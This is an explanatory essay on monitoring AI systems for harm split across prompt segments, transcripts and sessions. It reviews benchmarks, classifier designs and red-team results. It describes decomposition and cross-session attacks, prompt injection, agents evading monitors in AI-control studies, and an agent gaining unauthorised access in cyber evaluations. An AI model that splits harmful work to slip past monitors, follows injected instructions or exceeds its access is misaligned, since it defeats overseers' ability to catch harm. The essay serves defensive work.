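*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, criticises the lack of published figures for complete pipelines. It notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how often those attacks then pass through the later filters and reach a human reviewer. The test with five transcripts partly answers this criticism, but it is far too small to settle it.

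It also leaves distributed harm largely untested. Only exchanges that a monitor has flagged are summarised, so harm split between transcripts that each look innocent could be filtered out before the step meant to connect them. The clinic's developer would make the same mistake by summarising only segments with high risk scores to make fewer calls, since the note and the list both score low.

A search that runs before the check can also miss evidence. In 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The search missed a set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident when they scanned that set later.

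### CUAHarm

An outside test of the method found a smaller benefit than Anthropic's account might suggest. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CUAHarm, a benchmark that includes 52 harmful tasks for an agent with access to a computer, such as disabling a firewall and adding a hidden user with full privileges. The agent works in an isolated environment for up to 15 steps, and software then checks the state of the machine.

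The baseline monitor is a language model that judges each step from the task instruction, the agent's action and the agent's written reasoning. If it flags any step, the whole task counts as malicious, which is the any-segment rule applied to steps. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent, this monitor caught 76.9% of the tasks when it ran on Claude 4 Sonnet and 75.0% when it ran on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

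Tian and colleagues then tried Anthropic's approach, which is to summarise individual interactions and combine the summaries into a report. In an earlier version of their paper, the improvement was at most 4%. In the current version, which includes newer models, it is up to 13%, with the larger gain for the newer monitor. If these figures are percentage points, they are equivalent to about two and seven of the 52 tasks.

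The monitoring score counts only malicious tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the monitor flagging more tasks of every kind, including harmless ones. The tasks are also a poor test of distributed harm, because many of the instructions state the harmful goal openly and a run of 15 steps is short enough for a model to read whole. CUAHarm therefore supports only the claim that summaries can help a monitor interpret a series of low-level commands.

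### Choosing what each record keeps

In the letters example, the result depends on what the records contain. The table gives possible records for the note and for Ben's entry in the mailing list:

| Type of record | Segment with the note | Segment with the list entry | Can the final check find the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | Prepares medical letters | Gives recipients for the clinic's post | No |
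| Longer summary | Describes which results are in which letters | Gives names and addresses for letters 1 to 30 | No, but it could ask for the originals |
| Extracted facts | Letter 14 contains Anna's medical results | Letter 14 goes to Ben | Yes |

The summary "Prepares medical letters" is accurate, but it describes the harmless bundles equally well. This happens because the model has to decide what matters in one segment without having read the others. A developer can make that decision in advance by requiring each summary to include certain fields, in this case the letter number, contents, patient and recipient. A short program can then do the final check.

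Fixed fields work only for harms that the developer has foreseen. If an instruction elsewhere tells the assistant to use the name one row below each letter, a record with those four fields omits that instruction, and the program compares the wrong names. It makes sense to add a field for instructions that affect other parts of the prompt, and to keep a sentence of free summary for anything unexpected. The final check should also allow for unexpected harms. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, instructs its judge to score harmful behaviour the same way whether or not anyone predicted it.

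Another option is to copy passages word for word. The monitor in *Back to Basics* (2026) first selects at least ten full quotations from an agent's record as evidence for or against suspicion, and a separate step evaluates them. The next section covers how well such monitors perform. A practical advantage of quotations is that a program can confirm that each one appears in the original. However, the model that selects them in *Back to Basics* reads the agent's entire record. A model given only one of the clinic's segments would have no reason to select the note as suspicious, so the developer would have to ask for facts of a certain kind instead.

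Records also need different lengths. If an entry in the mailing list takes 15 tokens, a 512-token segment holds about 34 entries. Keeping just the letter number and name for each might take 200 tokens, while a page of polite correspondence may contain nothing worth keeping. A strict limit of 100 tokens per record would force the model to drop entries from the list, where omissions would harm the clinic most.

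### Errors that rereading can and can't correct

A summary can invent a fact or leave out a real one, and rereading the segments behind a flag helps only with invented facts. Suppose a record wrongly gives Ben as the recipient of letter 14, and the final check flags the bundle and cites two segments. Someone who reads both, about 1,000 tokens in total, finds that the letter goes to Anna and clears the bundle. If the record leaves out letter 14, nothing directs anyone to the original. A developer can estimate how often summaries leave out facts by rereading a random sample of segments from bundles that passed, with the final check's policy in mind.

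Omissions matter more as the number of parts grows. If each record keeps the necessary detail 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both halves of the clinic's breach survive in 81% of cases. If the harm is split into seven parts, all seven survive in only 48% of cases.

Summarising the summaries makes this worse. If the clinic's only model had a 512-token window, it could read four 100-token records at once, with some room for instructions, so the 196 records would become 49 summaries, then 13, then 4. The note is in segment 16 and the list entry is in segment 139, so the model would see them together only when it judged the last four summaries. By then, each fact would have been condensed four times. If each fact had a 90% chance of surviving each round, both would survive in about 43% of cases. A longer window for the final check is a much better use of money than a more elaborate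 hierarchy.

### Text that influences the summary

The user's text may contain instructions or claims that affect what the summarising model writes. Sumers and colleagues keep their exact prompt secret to make this kind of manipulation harder, but secrecy is a limited defence. In its April 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledges that its wider monitoring of internal agents relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", and that someone with inside information could weaken the monitoring.

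Text can mislead a monitor even when it isn't written as an attack. One of CUAHarm's tasks was to overheat a computer's processor until the machine shut down. The monitor flagged the agent's commands when it saw only those, but classified the run as a legitimate stress test when it also saw the agent's reasoning. Including the reasoning usually improved detection, but here it supplied a harmless explanation. A free-form summary of a user's intent can do the same, especially if it repeats the user's stated purpose.

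Records should therefore separate what the text asks for from the reasons it gives. "Send letter 14 to Ben" and "the sender describes this as a test" belong in different fields, so that the final check can give less weight to the claim that it's a test. The summarising model also needs clear instructions to treat everything in the segment as material to describe, never as commands to follow. Those instructions won't stop every attempt to manipulate the model, and a program that matches extracted facts is only as reliable as the model that extracted them. The developer can also have ordinary software search the original text for names and letter numbers and compare the results with the records.

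### Privacy

A record of who has which medical results is itself medical data, and it is easier to search than 100,000 tokens of letters. Anthropic applies the same access rules to its summaries as to the original conversations. The clinic should do the same, and should delete the records once the check and any review are finished.

Removing personal details protects patients better but can destroy the evidence. *Clio* (2024) describes another Anthropic system, which groups conversations from many users by topic and can reveal coordinated misuse that no single conversation shows. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) reports that the system has instructions to remove personal details before it groups the conversations. Analysts can then study patterns without reading raw conversations, which suits *Clio*'s purpose. In the clinic's case, removing those details would reduce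 the records to "letter 14 contains a patient's results" and "letter 14 goes to a patient". Both statements would be equally true of the harmless bundles.

Consistent pseudonyms avoid this. If the records label Anna "patient 1" and Ben "patient 2" throughout, the final check can still detect that the results and the recipient don't match. The labels have to come from one list for the whole bundle, such as the clinic's patient register. If a model invented them separately for each segment, it might label Anna "patient 1" in the note and Ben "patient 1" in the mailing list, and the breach would look like a correctly addressed letter.

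## Reading the segments in order and remembering them

Hierarchical analysis condenses each segment separately, so the model condenses the clinic's note about letter 14 without seeing the mailing list that follows. A sequential monitor reads the segments in order and judges each one using the earlier ones as context. When it reaches Ben's entry in the mailing list, it can connect the entry to the note if it has kept the note in some form.

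### What happens at each step

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function. The view is the text the monitor receives at a given step. The cadence is when it gives a score, such as after every segment or every assistant message. The scoring function turns the view into a number, in their case a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The operator also chooses a threshold, and the first score to reach it blocks the exchange, ideally before the assistant carries out the action it has just announced.

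Separate checking is the simplest case because the monitor reads only the current segment. At the other extreme, the monitor reads all the text so far. Some monitors fall in between and read the current segment along with a short record of the earlier ones.

Suppose a full-history monitor reads the clinic's bundle in 196 segments without overlap. Segment 16 contains the note, which is harmless, so the score stays low. Segment 139 contains Ben's entry. If the monitor connects the entry to the note, it blocks the bundle and skips the last 57 segments.

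A monitor that gives 196 scores has 196 chances to raise a false alarm, but these are far from independent because the monitor rereads most of the previous step's text at each step. The operator can calibrate the monitor on whole harmless samples, as with a guard that checks separate segments.

When a prompt arrives all at once, most of this rereading is wasted because the last step covers the complete prompt. A monitor that can read that much might as well run once, at the end. Full-history monitoring makes more sense when text arrives over time, as in a conversation or an AI agent's work, and an early warning can stop the next action. The clinic's guard couldn't read the full history because its window is 512 tokens.

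### Rereading the history or keeping a record

A checker that judges segments separately reads each token once. A full-history monitor reads the clinic's first segment 196 times, and its total reading grows with the square of the length. A monitor with a record of fixed size reads the record and one new segment at each step, so its total grows in proportion to the length. The table assumes 512-token segments and a record of 1,000 tokens, and leaves out instructions and anything the monitor writes:

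| What the monitor reads at each step | 100,000-token prompt | 1,000,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Current segment only | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Current segment and a record | About 296,000 | About 3 million |
| Full history | About 9.9 million | About 978 million |

Operators can reduce the computation needed for rereading. Scoring after every tenth segment cuts the tokens read from 9.9 million to about 1.1 million, but the warning may come up to nine segments late. A server can also store its computations on the earlier text and reuse them at the next step, if the history hasn't changed and the question to the monitor comes after it. The model still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so a long history still requires a lot of computation.

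A record takes less compute but can lose the evidence. When the monitor reads the note in segment 16, it has no evidence that letter 14 matters more than any other letter. If the monitor rewrites its record at every step, the fact has to stay in the record through 122 rewrites before segment 139. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping the fact, it is still there at segment 139 in only 29% of cases. Even at 99.9%, the monitor loses it in more than one bundle in ten.

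Adding to the record without rewriting it is safer. If each segment adds 20 tokens, the monitor reads about 380,000 tokens of old records over the whole bundle, far fewer than if it reread the letters. But someone still has to decide what those 20 tokens should contain, as with the records in hierarchical analysis. Full history avoids that decision, but *LongGuard* showed that guard models can miss harmful text even when it is in their input.

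### DecomposedHarm

Much of the recent work on sequential monitors builds on a 2025 paper by Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues, *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. (A different Chen led *LongGuard*.) Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, contains harmful tasks for AI agents, each rewritten as a series of requests that seem harmless, and people checked the rewriting. The part about agents has 582 harmful series and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful series is labeled with the request at which the goal becomes achievable, which is the last request in 479 of them.

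Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor, itself a language model, that receives the user's requests so far but not the assistant's replies. After each request, it estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal, and it stops the conversation when the estimate passes a threshold. They compared ten models in this role, counting a detection as successful if it came at or before the labelled request. Small models with a carefully written prompt, plus examples or instructions to reason step by step, outperformed models built for long reasoning and cost a fraction as much.

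The Oxford team reran nine of the paper's prompts on two newer models, and the advice about prompts held up less well. With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, none of the four prompts that included examples could get the false-positive rate down to 10%. Even at the strictest possible threshold, they flagged between 10% and 31% of harmless series. Two of the four had the same problem with Qwen3.6. When asked to reason step by step, Gemma wrote 49 to 80 times as much text for a small gain in accuracy, while Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as much and became slightly less accurate. The rerun isn't an exact replication, because it also changed how the monitors sampled their answers and when they started scoring, but a developer should still test the plain prompt first.

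Chen, Joshi and colleagues also found that placing unrelated harmless requests among the harmful ones made the pattern harder to recognise. In the Oxford version of this test, each gap between two harmful requests had a 50% chance of containing a harmless one. With Gemma as the monitor, recall fell by one to five percentage points.

That is a much smaller loss than in *LongGuard*, but the texts are much shorter. The longer conversations average 42 messages, and the model that wrote the assistant's side produced only about 1,800 tokens for each. The result suggests that a monitor can ignore a few interruptions, but it gives little idea of what happens when 60,000 tokens of letters separate two facts.

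### The Oxford benchmark

The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of an assistant working with a user and software tools. The first set comes from DecomposedHarm. Since that dataset has only the user's requests, Pramod and colleagues had Gemma 4 write the assistant's replies and invent the output of every tool. This gave 1,165 transcripts, and another 582 with harmless requests mixed in. A second set of 2,828 covers prompt injection, where a tool returns text containing a malicious instruction. The assistant obeys the instruction in 1,881 of these transcripts and refuses in 947. The remaining 1,644 are copies of harmful transcripts that end with the assistant refusing to continue.

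Earlier tests mostly measured whether a monitor flagged a transcript at all, while the Oxford team also measured when it did. Their harm window, [E, O_exec], starts at E, the first message in which the assistant commits to anything harmful. It ends when the assistant carries out the overall goal, which they mark as O_exec, the first tool call at or after the message in which the assistant commits to that goal.

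Suppose that, in a version of the clinic's case, the assistant announces in message 10 that it will open Anna's medical file for someone with no right to see it. In message 30 it announces that it will send her results to Ben, and in message 31 it sends them. The window runs from message 10 to message 31, so a first flag from the monitor at message 5 is too early and one at message 32 is too late. The timing score is the share of harmful transcripts in which the first flag falls inside the window. Half of the windows for split requests are no longer than ten messages, and the median window for injections is two messages.

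Another language model, Claude Opus 5, chose the start of each window for the split requests without seeing the stated goal. When a model from a different company relabelled 40 of the transcripts, it picked the same message in 27. So small differences in timing scores don't mean much.

### Current message against full history

The team tested 17 monitor configurations, 14 of which were general language models with different instructions. The other three used ready-made guards. Four of the general ones matter most here:

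- The current-message monitor reads one message from the assistant and rates the action in it.
- The full-history monitor reads everything so far and rates the overall intention of the tasks.
- The full-history action monitor reads the same text but rates only the assistant's latest action.
- The extract-and-evaluate monitor uses two calls. The first copies at least five quotations from the history, and the second judges those quotations and the original task without seeing the rest.

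The figures below are for monitors running on Gemma 4. AUC is the same measure as AUROC in Ronchetti's tests, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Recall and timing were measured at thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| Monitor | AUC, split requests | Recall, split requests | Timing score, split requests | AUC, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 | 0.921 |
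| Full history | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 | 0.521 |
| Full history, action only | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.985 |
| Extract and evaluate | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 | 0.990 |

On split requests, the current-message monitor missed about 22% of harmful transcripts and the full-history monitor missed about 4%. These two monitors also answer different questions and score different messages, so the action monitor is a fairer comparison for the effect of memory. It missed about 6%, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the history. The current-message monitor's 78.4% recall is uncertain, because when the team resampled the data, in 12% of the samples no threshold met the 10% limit.

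All nine models that ran both monitors did better with the full history, gaining between 0.033 and 0.089 in AUC. A model with two billion parameters reached 0.941 with the full history, higher than any of the nine scored on the current message alone, including OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 0.935. An operator with a limited budget may therefore get better results by giving a small model the full history than by giving a large model only the current message.

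Extract-and-evaluate performed about as well as full history on split requests and had the best timing score. It doesn't save much reading, because the first call rereads the full history at every step. The benefit is that the second call judges a short list of evidence. The method was less reliable on Qwen3.6, where its recall was 86% and dropped to 54% when the team fixed the threshold in advance using a small sample of harmless transcripts.

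A 10% limit on false positives is also lenient. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, it allows about 100 false alarms for each harmful one. The three simpler monitors were each tested against two kinds of attack. With a 2% limit, five of these six combinations had no workable threshold on Gemma, because too many harmless transcripts received the highest possible score.

### Early warnings

The full-history monitor has the best recall in the table and the worst timing score. It loses almost all of its timing credit by flagging before the window. With a threshold fixed in advance, its first flag came before the window on 89% of harmful transcripts and inside the window on 4%.

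The full-history monitor's low timing score is partly an artifact of the scoring method. The monitor scores the user's messages as well as the assistant's, so it often flags a harmful request one message before the assistant agrees to it, but the window can start only at an assistant message. When the researchers counted only the scores on assistant messages, the timing score rose from 0.166 to 0.410, close to the action monitor's 0.433.

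The researchers also examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen marked preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the assistant would send later, which the labelling rules deliberately left outside the window. For two others, the label was probably a few steps late, and only one flag was a clear mistake. The low timing scores are therefore weaker evidence against these monitors than they seem, and the paper treats them as a lower limit on useful detection.

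Whether an early flag is a problem depends on what happens next. If the clinic holds its post until a staff member has looked at each flag, a warning during the preparation is welcome. If software automatically ends the conversation, it does so before anyone could point to a harmful step, and the user has good reason to complain.

The published timing scores are also somewhat inflated, because the team chose the threshold that scored best on the test data. With thresholds fixed in advance, the action monitor's score halved to 0.214, while the current-message monitor's stayed at 0.334.

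### Injected instructions and refusals

On injections, the full-history monitor did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.521. Every transcript in that set contains a malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the assistant refuses to follow it. The monitor rates the intention of the whole conversation, so the instruction raises the score even when the assistant refuses. The monitor gave 63% of the harmless transcripts the maximum score of 10.

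Asking about the assistant's latest action instead raised the AUC to 0.985, while the AUC on split requests fell by only 0.008. But a guard that checks a prompt before the assistant starts can't use this question, because there is no action to rate yet.

The 0.521 also depends on what counts as an error. A detector such as Prompt Guard 2 is meant to find malicious instructions in documents, so it would be right to flag one even if the assistant later ignored it. For an operator who wants to know whether the assistant did anything wrong, the same flag would be an error.

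The same disagreement comes up with refusals. In one group of transcripts, the assistant refuses at the point where it would have taken its first harmful step. The team counts any flag on these as a false positive, because the assistant did no harm. The full-history monitor flagged 95% of them, the action monitor 47% and the current-message monitor 28%, although the thresholds allowed flags on only 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. The full-history monitor gave the refusal itself an average score of 9.3 out of 10. When a monitor is asked about the user's intention, the assistant's explanation of why a request looks like fraud counts as confirmation that the intention is bad.

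Pramod and colleagues concede that the harmful request is still there, so suspicion is reasonable. A company investigating abusive users might want those flags, but if a company only wants to stop harmful actions, the flags take up reviewers' time after the assistant has already dealt with the problem.

### Why one message is often enough

A monitor that reads one message at a time should do poorly if each request in a series is truly harmless. An AUC of 0.904 is therefore surprisingly high, and it suggests that some requests in the test data may be recognizably harmful on their own.

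The formal condition applies to the user's requests, but the current-message monitor reads the assistant's replies. A reply can be harmful by itself even if the request was vague. In 312 of the 512 labelled transcripts without added harmless requests, the assistant committed to something concretely harmful, such as entering an account without permission, before it reached the final goal. The monitor has to recognise only one such step.

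Gemma's replies may have made this easier. The researchers gave Gemma the harmful goal because the requests were often ambiguous on their own. As a result, it sometimes acted on the goal too soon. Its wording could also have revealed the goal in ways that a real assistant's wouldn't.

Two checks found no sign of such a leak. In the first, Gemma rewrote 50 harmful transcripts without seeing the goal, and the monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before. In the second, the team hid the user's stated intention and then the assistant's explanations, and recall went up. But both checks used the full-history monitor, and in the first, 34 of the 40 initial flags were on the user's messages, which the current-message monitor never reads. The checks therefore provide little evidence about the current-message monitor, where a leak would matter most.

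Harmless transcripts are probably also easier to tell from harmful ones in the benchmark than in the clinic's case. The benchmark's harmless series are ordinary multi-step tasks of similar shape, so a monitor may recognize them by their topics and actions. The clinic's four bundles differ only in which names go together, and with the scores invented for them earlier, both the sum and the maximum have an AUC of exactly 0.5. Harm in the benchmark is distributed in that several requests add up to it, but many of the transcripts also contain a step that looks bad on its own. A monitor could do well on them and still miss Ben's letter.

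Length is another difference. In the transcripts without added requests, Gemma wrote an average of about 1,400 tokens per transcript, so the full history is only a few pages. Ready-made guards do fairly well at that length. Llama Guard 4, one of the worst on long texts in *LongGuard*, reached an AUC of 0.913 on split requests when it received the conversation so far.

### Adversaries who plan around the monitor

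Pramod and colleagues caution that a good result on their benchmark suggests a monitor will catch unintentional breaches of policy, but doesn't show how well it would work against someone trying to avoid it. They ran a small experiment in which a language model reworded transcripts after learning why a monitor had flagged them. At most five out of 40 got past the monitor with the harm intact. But the model couldn't change what the assistant had done in the transcripts, whereas a real adversary can try a different plan.

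They contrast this with two studies in which the AI agent is the adversary and chooses its own actions. In *SLEIGHT-Bench* (2026), a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten attempts at each, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Distributed attacks in Persistent-State AI control* (Hills, Caspary and Stickland, 2026), agents spread a hidden task over several changes to a program, and at least 65% of the attempts evaded detection. Showing the monitors more history didn't solve the problem, and only a monitor that tracked suspicious details as they built up caught the attacks.

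That last result complicates the choice between rereading and keeping a record. Rereading the full history guarantees that the evidence is available, but the monitor has to find it again each time. With a record made for the purpose, the monitor can keep a weak suspicion from an early step and compare it with a later one. It seems sensible to use both when the history is short enough, and to rely mainly on the record when it isn't.

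### Long runs by AI agents

Developers of AI agents have met the same problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI began monitoring the whole trajectory (the sequence of actions in a run), added new tests, trained the model further and gave users more control.

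Sequences need watching because an agent can work for days taking actions that are each acceptable by themselves. A control on single actions can block a forbidden action or ask the user to approve a sensitive one, but neither helps in that case. OpenAI made several changes together, so its account can't show how much the monitoring contributed, but it does show that a leading developer no longer considered checks on single actions enough.

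### Pieces in separate sessions

A monitor can use only the history it receives. If a user starts a new session for each piece of a harmful goal, and the monitor keeps nothing from earlier sessions, it checks each piece separately even if it reads the full history of every session.

Criminals already work this way. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by Cisco's Talos security researchers in August 2026, draws on logs that AI tools had left on criminals' computers. The researchers found people splitting risky work across sessions and files, and building the components slowly enough that the models' safeguards didn't respond. One toolkit divided its work among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles, none of which had the full objective. The researchers found little or no sign that the models objected. In another case, a model did object, but only after it had built the basic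 tool the user wanted.

The logs are good evidence that splitting happens outside the laboratory. They don't establish how common it is, because they come from people careless enough to leave them behind. Talos also found that splitting was often unnecessary. Many users got help simply by claiming to own the system they were targeting, and some switched to models without safeguards. If someone ran such a model on their own computer, no AI company's monitor would see what they did with it.

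In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much separate sessions help an attacker. They divided two harmful goals into steps and gave the steps to nine models in three ways, with 20 attempts for each combination. An attempt succeeded if the combined results met at least half of a list of criteria. The success rate was 18.7% when all the steps were in one message, 26% when they were in successive messages of one conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own session. The models also refused less often as the steps moved further apart. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase in success rate.

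Their detector keeps a compact record for each user. Experts first list the components that an attack needs. For a phishing attack, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template, and instructions for hosting a page. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each component as present or absent. The system combines the marks from all sessions, so a component counts as present once the assistant has supplied it. If the user has collected a large enough share of the components for any attack, the system flags the account.

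In the notation of the paper, session j gives a vector vⱼ of ones and zeros, and the user's inventory is

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

The record never grows, and later sessions can't erase anything from it. This solves the problem of the 122 rewrites, at least for components the experts thought to list. The system ignores what the user claims to want, because a user can easily write a false explanation but would find it harder to disguise a working form.

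Isak and Dressman compared this with two other detectors on 336 scenarios:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet's inventory | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Looking across sessions clearly helps, since both methods that do it find far more attacks than separate checks do. The evidence that an inventory is better than a selection of messages is much weaker, because if half the scenarios were attacks, a difference of three percentage points in recall would be only about five scenarios.

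Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors, although the paper's introduction says it weakened the detector based on selected messages. Repeating an attack session many times weakened that detector more, because the copies could fill all 20 places. Its recall fell from 59% without copies to 43% with 25 copies, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. The figures in between rise and fall irregularly, and each is based on about 100 attacks, so they support the general idea better than any exact comparison.

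Because the inventory is permanent, ordinary users can also come to look like attackers. Web developers build login forms, write email templates and set up hosting for legitimate reasons. Suppose an ordinary user has a one-in-1,000 chance of receiving each of three components in any session, independently of the others. After 1,000 sessions, about 25% of such users will have all three. The harmless scenarios in the test included random conversations with ChatGPT, which probably contain few users like that. An operator could let old entries expire, but that would also help a patient attacker.

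An inventory also lists components but not how they fit together. In the clinic's case, it could record that the assistant had handled a patient's results and addressed a letter to Ben. The same entries would be true of the bundle in which Ben receives his own results.

Affordable monitoring across several contexts remains an open problem, partly because the operator has to know which sessions belong together. Isak and Dressman group sessions by user ID and assume that the attacker uses only one account. They suggest that payment details or device information might link one person's accounts.

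## Judging the model's response together with the whole prompt

The assistant has to combine separate pieces of information to do its job, so its response often shows how they fit together, which an inventory of what a user has received can't do. Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts an envelope and a cover note for letter 14, and the draft begins "To Ben. Enclosed: Anna's medical results." This short text puts the addressee and the contents side by side. It closely resembles the sentence that the clinic's guard already flags reliably, so a check on the response would catch the breach.

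Whether the response alone reveals the breach depends on how much the assistant writes. If it prints only "Letter 14: Ben", the response looks harmless by itself, and the fact that makes it a breach is only in the note near token 8,000, so the checker needs both the response and the prompt. A classifier that judges the two together is called an exchange classifier.

Even a guard with a short window can use the response to narrow its search. Checking every pair of segments in the bundle takes 19,110 calls because any two might belong together. The response supplies one half of the pair. If the envelope takes 20 tokens, a 512-token guard can check it alongside 492 tokens of the prompt at a time, which takes 204 calls. One of these calls will include the whole note, unless a segment boundary splits it. The number of calls grows linearly with the prompt's length, not quadratically. But each envelope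 needs its own set of calls, and the guard will miss a breach that depends on the response and two distant parts of the prompt. The developer would also have to measure the false-positive rate over all 204 calls.

### Anthropic's separate checks

The best-documented exchange classifier comes from Anthropic, which built it after finding weaknesses in an earlier design. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the earlier design. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier judged the prompt, and another judged the response alone. At every token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete response was to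 be harmful, and it stopped the response if the estimate passed a threshold.

In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with these two classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in checking the prompt and the response with separate classifiers. The prompt classifier could miss a harmful request scattered in pieces through a mostly harmless prompt. The response classifier could miss a harmful response that made full sense only with the prompt, for example because it used innocent names for dangerous chemicals. The prompt and the response were in effect two long segments judged separately, so harm could be split between them.

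These evasions also made the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Anthropic's researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers the model's performance less.

### How the exchange classifier works

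The exchange classifier first judges the prompt alone. As the assistant writes, the classifier judges each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the response so far. To limit computation, it reuses its stored results from processing the earlier text.

Anthropic ran its existing prompt classifier, built from the small language model Claude Haiku 3.5, on whole exchanges instead of training a new one. Cunningham and colleagues expected this to help because the assistant often reassembles a scattered request when it responds, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained the classifier to block.

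That explanation doesn't cover all distributed harm. A classifier that recognises odd-looking reassembled text may still be unable to connect two ordinary facts. Ben's name on an envelope looks normal, so the classifier would have no such clue to the clinic's breach.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which presents a guard that reads the request and the response together, argues that the evidence of harm is usually in the response itself. A guard may therefore be able to recognize most harmful responses without the prompt. In the paper's experiments, step-by-step reasoning helped with subtle intent in prompts but not with responses, so one quick pass may be enough for many response checks. A guard still needs the prompt for exceptions such as "Letter 14: Ben".

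An exchange classifier also needs a context window that holds both the bundle and the response. Even with that window, *LongGuard* gives reason to expect that a guard will often overlook a short note among 100,000 tokens. One way to reduce this problem is to make the assistant list the patient, contents and recipient for every letter it prepares. A small guard or a simple program could then check that list without the prompt, provided the assistant fills it in correctly.

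### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic paid outside testers, or red-teamers, to look for a single method that would draw out detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, as scored by language models. The table compares the old system with three that judge whole exchanges. The last two are cheaper designs that Anthropic built later.

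| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

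The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old system and had less than half its rate of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, says that it "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half". The most serious attacks also seemed harder to find. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, and by the testers' own estimates they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours.

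However, the counts are too small to show that the rate halved. If vulnerabilities follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, the 95% confidence interval is about 10 to 32 per million queries for the old system and 1 to 32 for the exchange classifier. Intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so a direct test of the difference is better. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, and the 15 vulnerabilities were split between them at random in proportion to their queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about 25% of the time.

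Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result at least that favourable would occur by chance only about 4.5% of the time. But more things changed between the systems in this comparison. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, gave testers the old questions with their scoring criteria, and built the classifiers from newer models.

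Even the first two systems differ in more than the classifier's access to the prompt. The old system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference matters much, because the earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. But the old response classifier was also smaller than the Haiku model that replaced it, so some of the improvement may come from using a larger classifier.

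The more serious gap for distributed harm is that the published totals combine all kinds of attack. They don't show how many of the 13 vulnerabilities relied on scattering a request, or whether the exchange classifier stopped those.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The first stage screens all traffic and sends about 10% to the second, which decides whether to block. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so Anthropic could set a low threshold there.

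The first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second. If the second costs 1 unit per exchange, the average total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The two-stage system cost less than a fifth as much as the original exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from technical improvements, since replacing the original classifier with the newer second-stage model alone would have cut the cost to a third.

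The second stage can't catch an exchange that the first has cleared. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives, the system catches about 90%. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of its internal attack examples. That works for distributed harm only if the examples include it. The clinic might instead screen by topic, as Cunningham and colleagues say OpenAI does, and send on anything that mentions medical results. The first stage then wouldn't have to recognise the breach, but it would send almost all the clinic's post to the second.

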